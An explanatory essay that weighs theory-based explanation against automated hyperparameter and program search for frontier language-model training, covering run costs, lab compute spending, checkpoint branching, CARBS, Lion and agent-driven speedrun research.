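# Does the cost of frontier training runs make explanation more valuable than search?

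## The argument that costly training runs favour explanation

A training run turns a neural network into a working AI model. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start random. The developer repeatedly feeds in a batch of examples, measures how badly the network predicts them, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a large language model, the examples are text split into words or word fragments called tokens, and a single run can last months.

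Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe such a system by four components, all of which the developer chooses before the run begins: an architecture (how the layers of the network are built and connected), a dataset, a task that defines what counts as error, and a learning rule. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

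Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss, the model's prediction error. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. It is one of many hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. Others are the number of examples in a batch, the spread of the random starting values, and the width and depth of the network. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) calls the learning rate perhaps the most important of the training algorithm's hyperparameters.

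Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, about six per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, so compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

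Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by reward), then shapes its behaviour and skill. A frontier run is a training run at or near the largest scale any developer currently uses. A trial is a full or partial run that a developer makes to test one choice.

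### Search and explanation

A developer who needs a learning rate for a new model can train the model twenty times, with a different value each time, and keep the value that gives the lowest loss. The developer learns which value worked best without needing to know why. This is search, even when a clever program picks the next value to try. *Tune As You Scale* (Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues, 2023) treats hyperparameter tuning this way, as optimizing a black box that is expensive to evaluate.

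Another way is to start from a rule for how the learning rate must change with the size of the model. A neuron in a layer twice as wide adds up twice as many inputs. One update shifts all of its incoming weights in a coordinated direction, so the same shift per weight moves the neuron's output about twice as far. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the remedy is to divide the learning rate of the middle layers by the factor by which their width grows. If 0.001 is the best value for those layers at width 256, the value at width 8,192 is 0.001 ÷ 32, or about 0.00003. The rule is part of maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out for Adam and turned into a tuning method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

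The reasoning behind the rule is an explanation, meaning a human-readable account of why a training choice has its effect and under what conditions. The rule works only if the layers are wide enough for the theory of very wide networks to apply and the developer also rescales the starting values and the other layers' learning rates.

The rule does not supply the 0.001, however. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) separates the constants, which a developer tunes for the problem at hand, from the exponents, which determine how each setting changes with scale. In the example, theory gives the exponent, but the developer still has to find the constant by search. With this kind of explanation, the developer can do that search at a size where trials are cheap.

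### Three grades of understanding

People who say that they understand a training choice may mean rather different things, and the learning rate supplies an example of each.

The weakest grade is a fitted regularity, a formula that matches measurements without any account of why it should. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at up to seven learning rates each. They then fitted the best value as a function of parameters N and training tokens D:

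η = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509)

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the best learning rate by about 0.60, and increasing the data tenfold multiplies it by about 0.45. The formula doesn't explain its exponents or show where it will stop holding. The same is true of scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to model size, data or training compute. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to Kepler's laws, which astronomers found before anyone could derive them, and say the field does not yet know why loss follows a power law or what sets its exponent.

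A derived rule such as μP goes further, because its exponents are predicted before any measurement by analysing what happens to a network as its width goes to infinity. Developers can use it to keep updates at a sensible size, but it doesn't describe where those updates lead.

The strongest grade of explanation is an account of the mechanism. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the loss looks like ½λθ², and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). Once λ exceeds 2/η, that factor falls below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last, so in this approximation training diverges. In experiments that compute every update from the whole dataset, however, the steepest curvature climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, a regime that researchers call the edge of stability. In the account that Simon and colleagues review,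 the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, where the oscillations die down. This explains what the learning rate does, which is to limit how steep a valley training can settle in. The account is incomplete, because nobody has a quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why the curvature climbs in the first place, and the extension to the learning rules that language models use is unfinished.

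A method with more theory behind it does not always give better settings. Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted formula with an extended version of the μP method on models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The models that used the fitted formula scored clearly higher on two tests of general knowledge. This is only one comparison on one architecture, but it is a reason not to assume that a method will work better at scale just because it is based on theory.

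### The premises

The argument for explanation runs as follows.

1. Search needs many trials.
2. Developers cannot afford many trials at frontier scale.
3. Small trials do not reliably settle large-scale choices.
4. An explanation carries over to large scale where trial results do not.
5. So explanation adds capability that search cannot.

It combines claims that different authors make for different purposes, and they are not equally secure.

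Premise 1 seems true for small models. Testing twenty values of one hyperparameter takes twenty trials, and testing every combination of twenty values each for two hyperparameters takes four hundred. Real systems have a dozen or more. But larger models may need fewer trials. When Lourie and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random, 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. At the larger size, five random draws would have about an 80% chance of including at least one such setting. However, 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin for a frontier developer, and frontier models are far larger than 134 million parameters.

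There is little dispute about premise 2. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described extensive tuning of the model itself as "not feasible" for very large runs. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* reports that the cost, estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, makes developers want to train each model only once.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reported that the largest advances in training methods have historically shown little or no benefit at small scale. The evidence is a literature survey and tests on one small model of 165 million parameters, so it is suggestive at best. AI researchers interviewed by the research organisation Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could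 replace large ones. The same difficulty arises in post-training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of a method that trains models on preferences between answers, found that hyperparameters did not transfer reliably across scales and model families. Lourie and colleagues, however, argue that small trials mislead mainly because researchers tune small models too little. They think careful tuning makes such trials informative about model design, though not yet about the choice of data.

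The closest statement of premise 4 comes from Simon and colleagues, who expect a mature theory to replace trial and error with more reliable principles and cite hyperparameter transfer as an early instance. They offer this as one reason among several for building a theory, and do not derive it from the cost of trials. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, presents a sceptic's objection that machine learning is empirical and "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." If so, an explanation also needs testing at the scale where it matters, and under premise 2 that test becomes more expensive too. Explanation still has an advantage, because a single large run can check a definite prediction, whereas search has to compare many runs.

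The word "cannot" makes the conclusion too strong. Josephson suggests that experiments well below frontier size, guided by researchers' taste and theoretical understanding, probably give enough signal to identify the changes that help only at scale. If so, explanation is valuable because it makes search cheaper by helping researchers decide which trials to run. It could still be unusually valuable on this view.

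### Four replies

One objection to premise 3 is that scaling laws let a developer forecast a large run from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Another is that a developer can tune a small proxy model and use its settings for the large one. *Tensor Programs V* reports beating the published results of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with settings from a 40-million-parameter proxy, for 7% of the cost of pretraining. An objection to premise 2 is that trials can become cheaper, since, as Forethought argues, an algorithm twice as efficient allows twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Finally, one can object to the step from the premises to the conclusion, because AI systems might come to understand training in a form that no human needs to read. That understanding would still carry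 over, but it would not have to be a human-readable explanation.

Proxy tuning is an awkward objection to the argument. When it relies on μP, it overcomes the failure of small trials with a derived rule, and so supports premise 4. Other ways of extrapolating from small trials need no theory. Zhou and colleagues used a fitted formula, and the search program of Fetterman and colleagues learns how the best settings shift as the cost of a run rises. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether extrapolating to a large run requires an explanation or only a good enough fit.

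### The safety stake

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to help people understand AI. The essay *AI for AI safety* lists improving the general scientific understanding of how AI works as one way to use AI labour in evaluating risk. Steinhardt, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, proposes AI tools that explain training data, learned representations and behaviour, so that people can steer and align the system. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) recommends "co-improvement", in which humans and AI raise each other's ability and understanding, as safer than AI that improves itself alone. It predicts that co-improvement would also speed up research.

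If people use such help to build safer successors, the same understanding may also make the successors more capable, which would be a spillover from safety work. Simon and colleagues hope for a single theory that would both improve performance from the same compute and data and provide a clearer basis for oversight and control.

How worrying this spillover is depends on whether search would have found the same improvements anyway. If it would have, a safety researcher who explains why a training choice works gives developers little that they would not soon have had. If small trials mislead and large ones are too expensive, the researcher gives developers something they could not have learned from more trials. The spillover per insight is then larger, though its actual size has to be settled by evidence.

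An explanation that people can read matters more for oversight than for capability. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply in part that some human oversight of AI will be necessary, and that oversight needs a theory people can follow. A developer who only wants a better model doesn't need such a theory. If an AI system understood how to train its successor, but only in terms no person could read, that developer would get the capability and the overseers would have nothing to check it against.

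## What a trial costs at the frontier

How many trials developers can afford at frontier scale depends on the price of a full-size run and on their budget. Both have changed quickly, and not always at the same rate.

### Pricing a run

The price of a run starts from its training compute. Of the six or so operations per parameter per token, two process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four work out the gradient. For N parameters and D tokens, that gives

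training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In many large models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N counts only those.

To turn compute into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

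At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. One chip at 25% utilisation does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run needs 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost falls to $120 million with the most favourable values in the assumed ranges and rises to $560 million with the least favourable. By the same arithmetic, a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens costs about $270.

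The price per chip-hour is hard to determine. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that a run costs about twice as much, on average, at cloud rental prices as it does when counted as wear on owned hardware plus electricity. Short-notice rental prices are at least 40% above their February low, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, which also cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour. These chips are much faster than an H800, so the price per operation has risen far less than the price per hour.

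The formula also leaves out the cost of staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

### Fifty-nine trials

Suppose a full-size run costs $500 million and the developer chooses hyperparameters at random from some range. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of settings, so the chance that n draws all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at n = 59. Fifty-nine trials therefore give a 95% chance of landing in the best 5% at least once, however many hyperparameters each draw sets.

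Running those 59 trials at full size would cost $29.5 billion, to tune a run that costs $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, each run uses 250 million chip-hours, or 104 days on 100,000 chips. Running all 59 in a row would take almost seventeen years, and running them at the same time would require 5.9 million chips.

Small models change the sums completely. With the data shrinking in step, a model 1/100 the size costs 1/10,000 as much to train.

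| Size of the trial model | Cost of one trial | Cost of 59 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | $500 million | $29.5 billion |
| 1/10 | $5 million | $295 million |
| 1/30 | $560,000 | $33 million |
| 1/100 | $50,000 | $2.95 million |

This saving depends on shrinking the dataset as well as the model. A small model trained on the full dataset would cost 1/100 as much as the full run, rather than 1/10,000, and fifty-nine such trials would cost $295 million. Small trials also waste more chip time, since Denain and Wu note that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Even if that doubled the cost, a search with both the model and the dataset at 1/100 size would cost about 1% of the full run.

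The number 59 depends on how good a result the developer will accept. Even the best 5% of a badly chosen range may contain nothing good. But at the 28.1% success rate that Lourie and colleagues found for their larger models, ten trials would give the same 95% chance, though at full size they would still cost $5 billion.

### Where the money goes

Developers spend far more on finding out what to train than on training it. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research compute with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models.

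| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | What the rest would buy, in repeats of those final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 9 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about 3 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about 7 |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Each total covers four quarters, ending in September 2025 for MiniMax and June 2025 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each period with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before it comes out. They estimated the compute for each model and priced it with the formula above. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unpublished compute figures. The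 OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

These estimates are very uncertain. One video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the final runs' share at MiniMax to about 12%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo from the final runs but not from the research total. The Z.ai total covers only computing services that the company bought from others. The shares are also based on dollars, and experiments get fewer operations per dollar than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

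Besides trials, the spending outside the final runs covers synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from), basic research, and models that the companies trained but never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it goes to comparing one training choice with another.

More recent figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, its AI model, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. The filing does not separate the cost of final training runs from that of experiments.

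Spending has kept rising since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows OpenAI's spending growing threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

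One can read these numbers as evidence against the argument for explanation. That argument assumes developers cannot afford trials, but they put most of their research compute into exploration, and they would be unlikely to do so if they learned nothing about large models from small experiments.

Yet few of those experiments can be full-size. If OpenAI had spent its whole 2024 exploration budget of $4.5 billion on repeating that year's final runs, it could have repeated them about nine times. The same money would buy 90,000 trials at $50,000 each. A developer with that choice will run many small trials and very few large ones, so premise 2 is true of full-size trials but not of trials in general.

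The split between exploration and final runs also affects how much an explanation could be worth. If exploration costs nine times as much as the final runs, an explanation that made a third of it unnecessary would save three times the cost of those runs, even if it led to no improvements beyond what search could have found. Denain and Wu make a related point that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the experimentation. Such companies would be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

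### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

People who argue for explanation usually assume that frontier runs will keep growing, making full-size trials less and less affordable. The historical record supported this assumption. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final run for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

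On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used far less. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI systems that do algorithm research to speed up those gains further.

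On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay about how developers could agree to limit the pace of progress. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

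If that is right, premise 2 gets weaker each year, because it depends on the cost of a run relative to the budget. With runs near 10²⁶ FLOP and budgets growing fourfold a year, the number of full-size trials a budget covers also grows fourfold a year. At $225 million per run, the $5.93 billion in Anthropic's half-year figure would have paid for about 26. Fifty-nine runs would cost $13.3 billion, or four months of Anthropic's total compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Spending that much to choose a learning rate would still be absurd, but a handful of full-size trials for an important decision no longer looks impossible.

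The statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the largest and most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that it could be true even if Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that the company's next big pretraining run, which it has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. At the H800 prices above, that run would cost $3.4 billion, though newer chips should lower the cost. McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data, so its figures may not apply to other companies.

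Chips running a trial cannot serve customers. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeds its compute, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company took in $16.29 billion of revenue on $2.38 billion of serving costs in the first half of 2026. That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute. If extra capacity sold at anything like that rate, the $225 million trial would cost the company more than a billion dollars in lost sales. In that case, the rental price of chips understates what a trial costs a developer that is short of them.

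The disclosure doesn't show how Anthropic found its better algorithms. One would expect a large research budget alongside modest final runs whether researchers found them through search or by using trials to test explanations.

### Testing at full size without a full run

A developer can test changes on a full-size model without paying for a second complete run. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, mainly so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Each checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters and the running averages used by the learning rule. The developer can restart from the same checkpoint several times, change one thing in each branch, and compare the losses.

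A branch that covers 2% of the tokens costs 2% of the run, or $10 million out of $500 million. Ten branches cost $100 million, which is expensive but possible. A lab can use them to compare learning rates, batch sizes or data mixtures for the next stretch of training, or to test remedies when the loss has become unstable. The checkpoint already fixes the model's width, depth, initialization and tokenizer, so the lab can't use branches to compare alternatives to those.

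Short branches can also mislead even about settings they can test. Lowering the learning rate lets the parameters settle further into steep valleys of the loss, so the loss drops almost at once. But smaller steps also slow progress along the valley floor, which shows only much later. A developer who picks the rate with the lowest loss after 2% of the tokens will therefore tend to choose one that is too low for the months of training that follow.

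A branch can also become a released model. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue pretraining their existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 trained for longer. If so, a change the developer introduces between two releases is tested at full size as part of making the product, although with only one branch there is nothing to compare the result with.

The end of training is particularly useful for comparing datasets. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero in this last phase, which reduces oscillations and noticeably lowers the loss. A developer can take one checkpoint and run the last phase from it once per dataset, mixing some of that dataset into the usual text. If the phase covers 1% of the tokens, each dataset costs $5 million to test on the $500 million model. Each run produces a nearly finished model, so the developer can give it ordinary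 tests of knowledge or mathematics as well as measure its loss.

Branches can be compared only if the learning rate falls in the same way in each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists a different learning-rate decay at the end of training as one way to make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning.

A final-phase test measures what a dataset adds to a model already trained on trillions of tokens. It cannot show what the same data would have done from the start of training, or how repeating it many times would affect the model. It also favours data that resembles the test questions, because the model was trained on that data just before the test.

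Early stopping spreads a fixed budget over more candidates. Suppose a developer starts 16 full-size runs with different settings and trains each on 1/16 of the tokens, which costs as much as one complete run. It then drops the worse half and trains the other eight up to 1/8 of the tokens, which costs another half a run. It keeps halving the number of candidates and doubling the tokens until one run is complete, and each round adds another half a run. The total is three runs, or $1.5 billion, compared with $8 billion for training all 16 to the end. With 64 candidates, the total is four runs, or $2 billion, compared with $32 billion. This is the cheapest way to search at full size, and many search algorithms build on it.

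Early stopping works only if the settings that lead early also lead at the end. With 64 candidates, it drops half of them after less than 2% of training. That is long enough to catch a run that diverges immediately, but too short to reveal much about one that would become unstable halfway through. It also eliminates slow starters. A high learning rate, for example, often looks worse than a low one until the final phase, when the rate comes down and the loss catches up. Small trials assume that a small model predicts how a large one will behave, which premise 3 denies. Early stopping makes a similar assumption, that the first part of a long run predicts how the whole run will turn out.

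Low loss in a branch also does not guarantee a better product, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not account for reinforcement learning. According to figures reproduced by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. These models had different amounts of reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that a better pretrained model gives a worse result. It does mean that a developer who wants to know how a pretraining choice affects the finished model has to pay to put every candidate through post-training as well. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in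 pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating text, which makes each operation more expensive.

These methods are least useful for testing a new architecture. Training usually has to start from random parameters, so the developer can't branch from a checkpoint or repeat only the final phase of an earlier run. Early losses may also be a poor predictor of later ones. The developer must either pay for the full run or rely on results from smaller models.

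## How automated search works and what it finds

Most search takes place on small models, and its methods differ mainly in how much information they use from each trial. Some use only the final score, while others also use the trial's cost, partial results or training logs.

### Choosing the next trial

Random search, the method in the 59-trial example above, needs only one number from each trial, and all the trials can run at once. It also tends to beat testing values on a grid. With 64 trials and three hyperparameters, a grid tests four values of each, while random search tests 64. If only the learning rate matters much, random search examines it sixteen times as finely with the same number of trials.

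Random search needs many draws when many settings have to be right together. If each of ten hyperparameters must land in the better half of its range, each draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the developer needs about 3,070 draws for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Bayesian optimisation uses the finished trials to choose the next one. After each result, the program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. The program picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which that setting would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

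This rule sometimes picks a setting with a worse predicted loss. Suppose the model predicts that setting A's loss will be 0.01 below the best so far, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that setting B's will be 0.01 above it, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvement is about 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B. The program tries B, because B might be much better and a bad result wastes only one trial.

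Bayesian optimisation needs a score that changes fairly smoothly with the settings, and trials short enough to run one after another. Twenty successive trials of three months each would take five years. Fetterman and colleagues point out that the method also often does badly with many hyperparameters, because most of a large search space is unexplored and the program uses its trials on remote, uncertain regions.

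Early elimination uses partial scores to stop weak candidates before they finish. ASHA, a common version, doesn't wait for a whole round of candidates to end. Whenever a chip is free, it continues a run that ranks among the best to have reached its stage so far, or starts a new run if there is none. When Fetterman and colleagues compared several tuning programs, ASHA did best on a reinforcement learning task and worst on image classification, so its reliability seems to vary with the problem.

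Many researchers don't use automated search. *Scaling Laws For Every Hyperparameter Via Cost-Aware HPO*, a paper from the AI company Imbue, cites an informal poll at a 2022 machine learning conference in which nearly half of respondents tuned by hand and at least two-thirds used fewer than 25 trials. Imbue built its own tuning program, CARBS, partly to make thorough tuning practical for large models.

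### How CARBS counts cost

A search for the lowest loss will tend to end up at the largest model and the longest training run allowed. CARBS, short for Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search, looks for the best score at every price. It repeats four steps:

1. Find the runs that no other run beats on both cost and score. These form the Pareto front.
2. Generate candidates by making small random changes to the settings of those runs.
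3. Predict each candidate's score and training time, using one Gaussian process for each. A third Gaussian process estimates the score that the front already reaches for that training time.
4. Choose the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the front at its own cost, after marking down candidates that lie far from the front or seem likely to crash.

Suppose the front has a loss of 3.0 after one hour of training and 2.7 after ten hours. A candidate expected to reach 2.9 in one hour counts as an improvement, even though that loss is well above the best on record.

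CARBS can tune many hyperparameters at once because it stays near the front and never has to explore the whole space. Fetterman and colleagues found that the basic rule rarely suggested expensive runs, so CARBS draws a cost at random before each suggestion and requires candidates to beat the front's score at that cost. It also repeats the least-tested run on the front at regular intervals, because one lucky result could otherwise lead the search towards bad settings.

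A line fitted through the runs on the front also shows how each hyperparameter should change with scale, because each of those runs is a good configuration for the compute it used. Fetterman and colleagues tested this on language models with 19 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning 19 hyperparameters over 340 runs. The search used 64 chips for 35 days, or about 54,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $108,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

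From these runs they estimated that the best model size and the best number of training tokens each grow as compute to the power 0.50. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found the same exponents in 2022 by varying only model size and training length. The CARBS results also suggested that as models get larger, the feed-forward layers inside each block should widen fastest, depth should grow more slowly, and the model's main internal width should hardly change. These trends were fitted to the results and don't explain why the best settings change with scale.

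### Preparing a 70-billion-parameter model

Imbue used CARBS to prepare a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a large part of the work was finding a useful way to measure performance. According to Imbue's *Open-sourcing CARBS*, standard multiple-choice tests provided almost no information about small models. Even Meta's Llama 2 7B, with seven billion parameters, scored about as well as chance, and small models tended to answer "A" to every question.

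The team solved this by briefly training each trial model on questions from 14 datasets, then measuring how much probability it gave to the correct answers on questions not used in training. This score could distinguish between models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and it gave similar results across repeated runs.

The first search, of more than 1,400 runs, focused on the training data. It tuned 21 hyperparameters: the weights of 11 datasets, three filters for web text, and the model's size and training settings. A large model might run out of good data, but a small one is normally trained on too little text for that to happen, so the team shortened every dataset in proportion to the trial model's size.

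In a second search of more than 400 runs, Imbue kept the data fixed and tuned seven hyperparameters on larger models. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, using 1% of the compute of the planned run. A curve fitted to this run and the small ones accurately predicted the score of the final model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

People chose the final settings by starting from Llama's published ones and changing some in the direction the trials suggested, towards a deeper and narrower network with a higher learning rate. Imbue trained only one model at full size, so the accurate forecast does not show that other settings would have done worse. After fine-tuning, the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B on most of Imbue's datasets but somewhat worse overall.

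In the search's small runs, a filter that removes text to which a simple language model assigns low probability seemed very helpful, but it gave no benefit when Imbue tested it on larger models. The team suspects that the search had picked up a spurious correlation. The search varied 21 hyperparameters at once, so a filter could look useful because it happened to appear in runs that were good for other reasons. The filter may also have helped small models but not larger ones. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the larger test was enough to reject the filter.

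Once Imbue had trained the 70-billion-parameter model, it could also search for settings at full size. It used CARBS to tune the settings for the brief training on test questions, which lowered the model's error on them from 0.192 to 0.169. Each trial changed the finished model only slightly, so it cost very little compared with training the model again.

### Searching over programs

A tuning program can choose only among options that a developer has listed. In evolutionary program search, the candidates are pieces of code. The search keeps a population of candidates, picks a few at random, copies the best, and makes a small change to the copy, such as adding, deleting or altering a line. It then scores the new candidate, adds it to the population and drops the oldest. Like random search, it needs only a final score from each trial, but it needs a great many trials because most random edits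 make a program worse.

The best-known result of this kind in model training is Lion, a learning rule that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their search started from AdamW, a standard version of Adam, and tested tens of thousands of programs by using each to train a very small model for a few minutes.

A search this large produces false winners, programs that do well only on the small tasks used to select them. The researchers dealt with them by testing the leading programs on tasks about ten times larger, and then about a hundred times larger, keeping only those that still beat AdamW. The surviving program was cluttered with lines that had little or no effect. People removed these and rearranged the rest into a rule of three lines:

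c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

In this rule, g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The rule blends the two and keeps only the sign of the result, so every parameter moves by the same amount η, up or down. The term λθ, called weight decay, pulls each parameter towards zero. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

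The sign term in the simplified rule is never larger than 1, so once a parameter's size exceeds 1/λ, weight decay pulls it towards zero more strongly than the gradient can push it away. Weight decay in Lion therefore limits how large parameters can stay. This explanation follows easily from the formula that people extracted from the search's output, but the search itself did not supply it.

In Google's tests, Lion cut the compute needed to pretrain some image models by up to a factor of five. On language models, its results were similar to Adam's or somewhat better, but it has not replaced Adam as the usual choice for training them. Muon, a newer optimiser devised by people rather than found by automated search, has had more success with very large language models. It first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible.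 Developers later used it to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 (METR, 2026).

### Agents that edit the training code

The speedrun is an unusually complete record of how improvements accumulate. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about 31-fold. METR classified each record by the originality of its idea. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a faster library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas, including Muon, contributed another factor of about 1.5.

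On this evidence, a search that made only modest changes could have found most of the speedup on that small model. But the contest rewards speed at only one model size, and the idea known to have reached frontier-scale models is one of the deeper ones.

Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person, and METR judged none of them to be deep. It cautions that they look much like other recent records, and that nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. A tuning program given only scores could have found that the setting made no difference, but it would not have found the bug.

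In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple system of this kind. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly, and, if the loss falls, keeps the edited code as the starting point for the next attempt. The procedure resembles evolutionary search with a population of one, except that the agent can read the code and choose a sensible change.

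The larger test for these changes is how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots, measures this time on a machine with eight chips. Karpathy wrote on the forum Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had cut it from 1.8 hours to 1.65 hours, or about 8%. Before that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in an existing speedrun project. The agent produced mostly tuning changes, but also some changes to the architecture that helped.

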